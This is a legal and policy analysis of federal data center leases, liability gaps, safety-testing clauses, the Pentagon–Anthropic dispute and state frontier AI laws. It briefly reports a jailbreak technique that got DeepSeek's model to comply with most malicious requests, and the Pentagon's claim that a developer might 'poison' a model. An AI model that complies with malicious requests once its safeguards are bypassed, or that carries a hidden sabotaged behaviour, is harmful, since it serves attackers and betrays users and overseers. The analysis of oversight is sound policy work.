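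The safety term is the part of the solicitation that comes closest to covering a dangerous model. A court would probably read it as a rule about fires, chemicals and traffic, because the department lists it among activities that are incompatible with the security and operation of the site. A lawyer could still argue that training a dangerous model "adversely affects" the community's safety. The department's list of possible adverse impacts supports the narrower reading. It includes noise, light, wildfire, water use and damage to relations with tribes, but nothing about what the computers might produce.

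The department also told bidders that the return to the government and their finances would count most in its choice. The project plan, which includes the security and risk management plans, was one of the two least important factors. This ranking makes sense for a landlord worried about an abandoned building on contaminated ground. The department expects the cleanup at Paducah to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

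Ending a lease is a powerful threat to the owner of a billion-dollar building, especially because the department could keep the building without paying for it. It is much less useful against a dangerous model, because the developer can copy the model's files to another data center within hours. The eviction would punish the building's owner, who may have had nothing to do with the model.

### Who can examine or stop a model

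The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is the federal body that knows most about testing AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The center tests models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, under voluntary agreements with companies, but it cannot require a company to hand over a model, fix a problem or delay a release.

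The Center for AI Standards and Innovation can test Chinese models more freely than American ones. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download and test without permission. When the center used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers, so they can limit how deeply the center examines a model before release, or refuse access altogether.

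The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to answer questions. Its demands for documents and testimony work like subpoenas, and courts can enforce them. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. In 2026 it opened inquiries into leading AI developers.

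If the FTC finds an unfair or deceptive practice, it can order the company to stop or ask a court to do so. A company that disobeys an FTC order can owe more than $50,000 per violation. The agency is strongest when a company has broken a public promise about safety. Winning refunds for people is harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the agency could no longer use its quickest route to court to get them. The FTC also cannot require a license before a company releases a model.

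The Energy Department has more direct power over its tenants than either of them does. Under the Oak Ridge terms, its staff could enter the site at reasonable times, or at any time in an emergency, and could demand new security measures. But they would be checking fences, cooling systems and foreign investors, and nobody in the department would have a duty to ask what models a tenant's customer was training.

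### A $40 billion loss

Suppose a frontier developer rents space in a data center on a leased Energy Department site and trains a model there. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests the model and finds nothing alarming. Six months after its release, criminals use it to break into software that hospitals, water utilities and payment companies share. The attacks cause $4 billion in damage from deaths, injuries and ruined equipment, and businesses that cannot operate lose another $36 billion in income. The developer could pay at most $15 billion, including its insurance and everything it could turn into cash.

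Victims might want to sue the Energy Department as landlord and the Commerce Department for missing the danger. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act, both claims would be against the United States, which is liable only where a private person would be. A private landlord who has handed over a property is usually not liable for harm caused by the tenant's business, and even less often for harm caused by the tenant's customer.

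If a court let the claim go further, the discretionary function exception would probably end it. Choosing a tenant, writing the lease and deciding how closely to inspect are policy choices, much like the spot checks in *Varig Airlines*. The department's wording helps the government, because the department "may" end a lease over a security risk but doesn't have to. The Act also excludes claims for misrepresentation, which is another obstacle to the claim about testing. In 1961 the Supreme Court relied on that exclusion to reject the claim of a home buyer who had trusted a careless federal appraisal.

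The company that runs the data center is a poor target for lawsuits too. It sells space and power, and courts seldom hold a supplier responsible for a customer's product unless there was some sign that the customer was dangerous. It was also probably set up for this one project, with its building mortgaged to lenders and standing on government land, so victims who won would collect little.

That leaves the developer, whose lease would not give it the contractor defense because it was carrying out its own plans, not the government's instructions. But victims would have to prove that it was careless and should have foreseen the crime. Most states also don't allow negligence claims for lost income by people who suffered no injury or property damage themselves, which could eliminate the $36 billion.

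| Who pays | Court holds the developer liable for everything | Court excludes lost income | Court finds the developer was careful enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $15 billion | $4 billion | Nothing |
| Data center company | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| United States | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Unpaid | $25 billion | $36 billion | $40 billion |

A richer developer would change only the first of these outcomes. Google could probably pay the full $40 billion if a court ordered it to, but no court would order payment in the other two cases. A developer's inability to pay damages is therefore only part of the problem, and may be the smaller part for the wealthiest companies.

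Victims' own insurance would cover some of the loss, and Congress could vote to help. After the Supreme Court rejected the Texas City claims, Congress passed a relief act in 1955 that paid about $17 million, roughly a twelfth of the $200 million victims sought. If Congress covered the same share here, it would pay about $3.4 billion.

The same campus might have a nuclear reactor, which the Oak Ridge solicitation encouraged. The Price-Anderson Act would cover a reactor accident, but no comparable arrangement exists for the data center.

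### The case for speed

Officials justify the hurry mainly by citing competition with China. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the program "the next Manhattan Project", and Trump wrote in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also promise jobs and new uses for contaminated land. The Paducah project is supposed to create 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

Benson Pham makes the argument more carefully in Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. Data centers can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in some places, and no single company can fix the grid, the permits and the financing. The government can fix all three, as it did for factories in the Second World War. Pham accepts that companies may capture such a program and proposes a national consortium with independent audits, funding tied to milestones and a vote in Congress every five years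 on renewing it. The East India Company's charter renewals are a good precedent for the regular vote. But Pham would also give private companies a majority on the consortium's board, as Congress did at the Union Pacific.

Critics doubt that the public supports these deals. In an Economist/YouGov poll from late August 2026, 63 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their own community and 19 percent favored one. The administration says the new campuses will produce more power than they use and so lower electricity bills. At Paducah the margin is small, since the gas plants would supply 2 gigawatts and the campus would need up to 1.8, and batteries store power without generating any. Tamborrino notes that the companies' pledge to protect other customers from higher bills is also nonbinding.

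Speed is a weak reason to leave liability out of a lease, though it is a good reason to use sites that already have power lines and a decent reason to shorten some environmental reviews. If construction at Paducah takes until 2031, three months of negotiating insurance for harm to outsiders would add about 5 percent to the schedule, and lawyers could do most of that work while the developer waited for permits.

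The government's own interests may also weaken its oversight. The Commerce Department runs the center that tests AI models, and it also announced the Portsmouth project jointly with the Energy Department. Under a memorandum that the United States and Japan signed in September 2025, the two countries split the cash from Japanese-funded projects evenly until Japan has received an agreed sum, after which the United States takes 90 percent. If the Portsmouth gas plants follow those terms, the federal government will earn more when the data center buys more power. There is no evidence that this interest has influenced any test.

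The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The White House had given him ethics waivers, saying his remaining holdings were not large enough to affect his work. He denied any conflict of interest.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

Britain has taken a similar approach on a smaller scale. In January 2025 it announced AI Growth Zones, where data centers get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. The first was at Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters, so Britain also started with government nuclear land.

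The British government has been more open about some of its agreements. It published its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, which is voluntary and not legally binding. The memorandum covers investment in infrastructure and sharing technical information with the government's AI Security Institute. The institute, like its American counterpart, tests models before release only when companies agree.

Victims who claimed that officials should have supervised a tenant's customer would probably lose in a British court too. Britain has let people sue the government for negligence since 1947 and has no statutory equivalent of the discretionary function exception. But its judges rarely hold that a public body had a duty to protect people from harm by someone else.

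## Safety conditions in leases, grants and contracts

The Energy Department asked bidders at Oak Ridge for a security plan and a cleanup bond. It could also have asked for tests of the AI models that the bidders' customers would train there, but it did not. A safety condition is a duty to prevent harm, which a venture accepts in return for public support. An agency that leases land, lends money or buys a product can often write one without a new law.

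### The parts of a condition

A safety condition has to be specific enough that both sides can tell when the company has broken it. The company has to produce evidence that it has complied, and somebody has to check it. There must also be a penalty, and a person or agency with the right to impose it. Leaving out one part can make the others nearly worthless. Congress set precise limits on land sales by the Oregon and California Railroad but no penalty for breaking them, and had to add one 47 years later.

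A severe penalty can deter a company less than a moderate one if officials are unlikely to impose it. Officials will hesitate to evict the owner of a half-built campus because the government would lose the jobs and electricity it wanted, and the company knows this. If the company has instead posted a $500 million bond, officials can take the money without closing the campus.

Usually only the government can enforce the terms of its contracts. Drug companies that want Medicaid to cover their products must sign agreements limiting what they charge clinics that treat poor patients. Santa Clara County in California, which ran some of these clinics, sued several of the companies for overcharging. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the suit because Congress had left enforcement to a federal department. Courts generally presume that members of the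 public cannot enforce a government contract, even one that benefits them, unless its wording shows otherwise.

A lease clause on outside testing might therefore read:

A government department that leases a site to a technology company could make safety testing a condition of the lease. The lease would cover any AI model trained on the site with more than 10^26 computing operations. The tenant could not deploy such a model, or let anyone else deploy it, until an approved evaluator had tested it for the dangers listed in the lease and 30 days had passed since the department received the full results. The department would approve only evaluators with no financial interest in the tenant or its customers, and the tenant would pay them. The department would have to forbid deployment of any model that exceeded a limit set in the lease. If anyone deployed a covered model in breach of these terms,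 the tenant would forfeit its $500 million bond, and any person the model injured could also enforce the terms and recover damages from the tenant. The tenant would have to include the same terms in every contract that lets a customer train models on the site.

The lease includes paragraph (f) because the tenant is often a property company and the developer is its customer. The word "shall" in (d) leaves officials no choice, which could help victims get past the discretionary function exception if the department ignored a bad result. A court would accept that argument more readily if the duty came from a regulation.

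The weak point is the phrase "trained on the Premises" in paragraph (b), because a developer can avoid the 30-day wait by training elsewhere. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 chips for 90 days and rents them at $2 an hour each, for a total of $432 million. A private data center charges 10 percent more, adding $43 million. If the finished model would earn $10 million a day, the 30-day wait would cost the developer $300 million, so it would train the model at the private site and use the federal one for something else. At these prices, training elsewhere saves money if the wait is longer than about four days.

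A developer could also do most of the training on federal land and finish it elsewhere, then argue that it had used too little computing power there for the model to count as "trained on the Premises." It could use the model internally for months without "deploying" it, depending on how the lease defined that word.

The department could close most of these gaps by making the lease cover every large model that the tenant or its customers deploy during its term, wherever they train it, but that would demand much more of the tenant. If the developer released four such models a year and each waited the full 30 days, the delays would cost it $1.2 billion a year. A company that could not get electricity anywhere else might agree, but one with other sites would turn the lease down.

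A court might also ask whether a government landlord can regulate what its tenants do elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that took federal AIDS money to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because it controlled their speech outside the funded program. Requiring a developer to test a model is different from requiring it to profess a belief, but developers would probably argue that releasing a model is speech.

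### Executive Order 14141 and its replacement

President Biden tried a milder version six days before he left office. The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) contains the text of Executive Order 14141, which he signed on January 14, 2025. It told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites for data centers able to train the most advanced models. They were to write ten terms into the leases or contracts, as far as the law and national defense allowed. Four of these concerned the safety and security of the models:

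- Tenants had to follow federal standards for protecting their facilities and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- Whoever owned or operated the data center had to sign a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" on the models' risks.
- Companies had to report their investors and exclude any that the departments objected to on national security grounds.
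- They had to join in regular assessments of what their models meant for national security, and offer those models to the government at market rates or better.

The evaluation term covered any model that a company trained, altered, ran or kept on the federal site, or that it obtained or used for its work there. This was broader than the sample clause. The term would still have covered a developer that trained a model in a private data center and then ran it on federal land. But the developer could have kept its most dangerous model off the site. The memorandum also bound the data center's owner or operator, which might not be the developer.

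The order named an inspector but set no test that a model had to pass and no waiting period, and it gave the institute no power to stop a release. Government testers would have had a better claim to see the models than under voluntary agreements, but companies would still have decided when to release them.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141 on July 23, 2025, before any company had signed a lease under it. The order that replaced it, Executive Order 14318 (*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, Federal Register, 2025), kept the plan to put data centers on federal land. The Energy Department had asked companies for ideas about its sites in April, and the law firm Pillsbury described the new order as part of the same effort. The new order has no terms on model evaluations, weight security or investors. It mentions security only in general phrases, such as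 making leases on military bases "subject to security and force protection considerations". The Energy Department's own solicitation, rather than the order, required bidders at Oak Ridge to submit a plan for a security review.

Government support for the companies grew at the same time. Biden's order required them to pay all costs, including fair market value for the land, while Trump's calls for giving them financial support.

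### From conditions to shares at Intel

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 backs its grant conditions with money. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to give the chipmaker Intel up to $7.86 billion toward factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon, paid in installments as Intel reached milestones in building and running them. If the projects earned much more than forecast, Intel would share the excess with the government, up to 75 percent of the grant under the program's rules. Congress also required recipients to return grant money if they substantially expanded advanced chipmaking in China or certain other countries within ten years.

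Intel had received $2.2 billion of its grant by August 2025, when the Trump administration converted the rest into shares. The government bought 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each, using $5.7 billion of unpaid grant money and $3.2 billion from a separate program to make chips for the military.

| Term | November 2024 | After the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | As Intel reached milestones | $5.7 billion at once, with the earlier milestones removed |
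| Profit sharing | If returns passed an agreed level | Dropped |
| Clawback on the $2.2 billion already paid | If Intel broke the agreement | Dropped |
| Spending the money on dividends or share buybacks | Restricted | Still restricted |
| Expanding in countries of concern | Restricted | Still restricted |
| Giving up control of the factories | Restricted | Still restricted, and the government can buy another 5 percent if Intel's share of its manufacturing business falls below 51 percent |

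The government took no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the board on most questions. Trump wrote that he had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. But the government gave up something of value for them, Intel's promise to build factories and the power to withhold money until Intel built them.

At Intel, equity replaced most of the conditions that would have made the company build on schedule. There was a reasonable case for the exchange. A clawback might have taken money from Intel when it was already short of cash, and shares let taxpayers profit if the company recovers, without arguments over what counts as excess returns.

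Owning shares doesn't always make a government reluctant to enforce its terms. If it owns a tenth of a company and claws back $2 billion, its shares lose about $200 million in value, leaving it $1.8 billion ahead. But if it orders a delay to the release of a dangerous product and the company's value falls by $10 billion, the government loses $1 billion on its shares and collects nothing in return. That loss is tiny beside the federal budget, so the pressure not to act probably comes less from the money than from officials' reluctance to announce a loss after boasting about a gain.

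Shares can also carry conditions. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the federal government received a "golden share" that gives it no profits but lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving production abroad and closing some plants early. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government block the release of a model that had not passed an outside test. The share would be harder to remove than a lease term because it would be part of the company's charter, but the sitting president would still decide whether to use it.

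OpenAI has reportedly offered the federal government a 5 percent stake. If the company were worth $800 billion, the stake would be worth $40 billion, as much as the loss from the imagined cyberattack on hospitals and water utilities. But the stake's value would fall sharply after such an attack, when the money was needed. Owning it would also give taxpayers a new reason to rescue the company.

An ordinary 5 percent stake in OpenAI would give the government little say, since other shareholders could easily outvote it. The government could sue, however, if directors neglected the company's public purpose. OpenAI's business is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, and Delaware law lets shareholders who own at least 2 percent sue them for failing to do so. But directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest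 would nearly always win. A 5 percent stake would therefore be a poor substitute for a testing requirement, though the government could ask for both.

### Do conditions slow everything down?

Many people who want the government to build more think that it attaches too many conditions to its money. When the Commerce Department opened the CHIPS program in 2023, it asked companies seeking more than $150 million to explain how they would provide child care for their workers. The columnist Ezra Klein called this habit "everything-bagel liberalism", meaning that officials add so many good causes to a project that it becomes unworkable. The first large award to be finalized went to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in November 2024, 27 months after Biden signed the CHIPS Act.

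Biden's data center order is even easier to criticize, because it set many conditions and still asked for full operation by the end of 2027. Officials had to consider sixteen kinds of criteria in choosing a winner, among them union-friendly labor agreements, water efficiency and experience with permits. Tenants had to match their electricity use with new clean power hour by hour. They also had to plan to offer spare computing power to small companies, and they had to either buy American-made chips or help a domestic supplier qualify.

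The delays in the chip program are weaker evidence against grant conditions than they seem. TSMC had been building in Arizona since 2021, and Intel broke ground in Ohio in September 2022, long before either had a final award. Intel later pushed the opening of its first Ohio factory back to 2030 or beyond, mainly because it lacked customers and cash, and not because of any child care plan.

Still, the objection is right about bundling unrelated duties. Requiring clean power may be good policy, but it doesn't affect whether a model can help someone attack a water utility. An official who must weigh sixteen criteria can also excuse failure on one because of success on another. A duty belongs in a safety condition if it reduces a danger that government support helps create. Testing a model that federal land and electricity made possible clearly qualifies.

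Bundling can also make a safety term easier to lose. The Trump administration objected to clean-power rules, but it kept the center that tests models and still makes voluntary testing agreements. It might have dropped the evaluation term anyway, but that term was in the same order as the clean-power rules, so one sentence removed both.

Even a single condition can cause delay if the agency is short of staff, because a 30-day review can take six months when nobody is free to read the results. The lease could let the company go ahead if the agency doesn't respond in time, but then an administration could disable the condition by cutting the reviewers' jobs. A better rule would let the company choose from several approved evaluators and start the 30 days when the evaluator sends its report, as the sample clause does.

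### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the government wanted to remove conditions that the company had set. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Their contracts allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

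These limits imposed a duty on the Pentagon but gave Anthropic little means of checking or enforcing it. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its promise.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's business partners, or invoke the Defense Production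 Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

The two threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second implied that the military needed it too much to do without it.

The Defense Production Act might have worked for the Pentagon, depending on what it demanded. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes between requiring a company to put the government's order for an existing product first, which the Act plainly allows, and forcing it to make something new. The Pentagon could say that Claude without the contract limits was the same model on different terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sold no such service to anyone. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting the company, thinks the breadth of the Act slightly favors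 the government on whether this would count as a new product.

Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been much harder to defend. Commerce Department rules normally let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused to order this, although the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law. Forced retraining would also raise the question of whether a company's choices about what its model will do are speech. But as Rozenshtein points out, Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat made Anthropic give in.

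Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

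In a four-page memo dated March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The first law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, from 2018, refers to "any person" and to anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a system. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the second.

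Judge Lin blocked the first designation and the two public directives in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it, that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a risk. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. When the evidence showed that it could not, government lawyers argued that it might "poison" a future version, but Lin noted that the military tests each new version before using it.

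The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the second designation, citing the active military conflict, and upheld it on September 25. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's job, and that Hegseth had broken neither the 2018 law nor the Constitution. The two courts therefore applied different laws and also disagree about the Constitution.

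The most important part of the appeals court's decision is how it read the word "manipulate". CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, quotes both sides in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority held that manipulating a system does not require a bad motive, so Anthropic's conduct counted regardless of its reasons. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been thinking of hostile actors who use deception. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that enforces limits the Pentagon considers unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" the product it sells.

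Henderson's reading seems closer to what Congress intended, since a published contract term is nearly the opposite of a hidden backdoor. But the majority's reading fits the text better, which does not say the manipulation must be secret.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling against the wider ban still stands.

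### Who should decide what the military does with a model?

The Pentagon appeals to democracy, arguing that voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a program, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, a commander would have to remember which ones applied to which software. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. Anyone planning an operation would find that intolerable, even if the company always said yes. On this view, the military can refuse to depend on such a supplier. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, treats this point as central to the government's victory.

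Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It had two reasons for its limits. First, its own testing had convinced it that Claude could not be trusted to choose and kill targets without human control, and a mistake could be irreversible. Second, surveillance law was written before AI. Federal agencies can buy data about people's movements from brokers, but generally need a warrant to get the same records from a phone company. An AI system might be able to study such data for everyone in the country, which human analysts could never do.

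Anthropic had a stronger case for a say over autonomous targeting than over surveillance of Americans, because a developer knows things about its model's reliability that the customer doesn't. The reliability question is also easier to settle. The contract could have allowed autonomous targeting once the model met an agreed error rate in tests run by the Pentagon's own testing office, which would have replaced the company's veto with an ordinary safety condition. Whether surveillance of Americans is acceptable is a political question, and Anthropic has no special expertise in it.

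"All lawful uses" is a weak safeguard if the law sets few limits. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the defense secretary can rewrite it. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should make the rules. If it did, the Pentagon's argument would be much stronger, because elected representatives would have debated what counts as lawful.

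The argument from democracy also fails to justify everything the government did. It justifies buying from another company, but not telling a shipbuilder to cancel the Claude subscription it uses for payroll. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made the first point to the appeals judges in May.

### Conditions the government does not want

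A company's safety condition protects people only while no competitor will sell without it, so Anthropic's limits might not protect anyone even if it wins every appeal. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and the Pentagon could give the same work to one of them.

Once a contract is under way, a company may also find it hard to enforce its limits on how its technology is used. Under the standard disputes clause in federal purchasing contracts, a supplier must keep working while it argues with the government about a breach. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* gives the example of Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon identify objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees asked Google to cancel the contract, but it finished the work and then declined to seek more. A developer that wants the right to suspend service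 if the military breaks its limits has to negotiate for it at the start.

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, writing safety limits into a government contract will be riskier for companies. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The ruling concerns one kind of exclusion and doesn't make safety limits illegal, but a company with billions of dollars in military sales will think carefully before adding a restriction that officials might call manipulation.

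The same problem affects conditions that the government itself imposes. If the sample clause were in force at a federal site and the Pentagon wanted a new model immediately, the Energy Department could waive the test. The bond would remain untouched, and the developer would welcome the waiver. Officials dropped Biden's evaluation term and Intel's milestones in much the same way, when those in charge no longer wanted them.

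Paragraph (e) lets injured people enforce the clause, but it would help them only if the lease also stopped the department and the developer from changing the clause. Under ordinary contract law, the two parties can usually cancel an outsider's rights until that person has relied on them or gone to court, and most victims would not know about the clause until after they were hurt. The lease could say that no waiver takes effect until 60 days after the department publishes it with its reasons. That would give Congress, the press and the developer's insurers time to object. A later administration could still leave the whole clause out of its next lease.

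## Safety duties and liability rules set by statute

A statute is harder to drop than a lease condition, because only a vote of the legislature can repeal it. It also binds companies that build on private land and take no public support, so a developer can't avoid it by turning down a federal site. A statute can also give injured people a right to sue that officials cannot waive. Three American states have passed safety laws for frontier AI developers since 2025, but none gives the victims of an accident a new right to sue.

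### Three state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, taking most of its duties from the other two states' laws (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

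The laws apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. California and New York impose the heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage.

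| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
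| Who can seek the fine | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |

New York first set its fines at $10 million and $30 million and then cut them, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. A $3 million fine is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that owes the heavier duties, and 1 percent of the $300 million that a 30-day delay would cost the developer in the lease example. Even if an attorney general charged several violations at once, a company in a hurry would often save money by breaking the rules.

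The main innovation is Illinois's audit requirement. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own plan, so a vague plan is easy to satisfy. The state also doesn't license the auditors or attach legal consequences to their findings, a weakness the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). CSIS says New York requires audits too, but legislators dropped that requirement from the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026).

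The Illinois and New York acts expressly bar private suits to enforce them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's law has no such clause, though it does let employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers. Victims everywhere can still sue for ordinary negligence, and the new laws may help them. For example, a company that published a plan to test for cyberattack skills and then skipped the tests would have trouble convincing a jury that it had been careful.

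### Preemption as a form of lent power

Congress can displace, or preempt, all three laws. Preemption is a form of lent state power because it gives legal protection to companies the government does not own. Like the monopoly that Elizabeth I gave the East India Company, it costs the Treasury almost nothing, and the people whom state law would have protected bear the losses. The defense contractor Fluor asked the Supreme Court for this protection in *Hencely* and lost because Congress had passed no law that blocked the suit.

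In late 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to sue over state AI laws and ordered cuts in broadband funding for the states that passed them, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

Members of Congress have offered to exchange preemption for federal duties, on terms that vary a good deal.

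| | Great American AI Act, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Senate draft, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Mainly developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Three tiers, set by computing power, revenue and AI spending | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Main duty | Publish a safety plan and hire a licensed verifier | The same, with verifiers only for the largest companies | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks |
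| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating the development" of models, for three years | Those on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | State AI laws, with details unsettled |
| Form | Discussion draft | Bill | Negotiators' draft, unpublished |

Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December 2026. Any still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

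Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the June AI draft with four colleagues. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers would face fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the draft's safety requirements. Trahan's office described the state safety laws as "federalized", since state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

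The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a more detailed test, under which a developer counts as large if it has taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. This covers a young company with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending, which the $500 million test would miss. Large developers must publish a safety plan and have an outside auditor check their compliance every year. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

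The verifier reports at least every six months on whether the company's precautions are adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The company has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended fixes, and the verifier has seven more days to judge its response. The bill fines a company that fails to reply, but it does not clearly require the company to make the fixes. The department might be able to require some of them by regulation.

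The bill's definition of adequate precautions resembles the test an economist would apply to a risky venture. But the benefits go mostly to the company and its customers, while strangers bear much of the risk, and the bill provides no compensation for them.

The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary immediately suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days, and the secretary could follow it with 90-day orders, renewed as long as the danger continues. Courts could not review the first order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

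This would settle the question that the Fable 5 restriction left open, because the bill makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But the same clause could weaken safety conditions in leases. A developer whose model had failed a test could argue that the Energy Department was using its lease to do what only the commerce secretary may do. The secretary also "may" issue an order but never has to, so the discretionary function exception would probably defeat victims' lawsuits over the secretary's failure to act.

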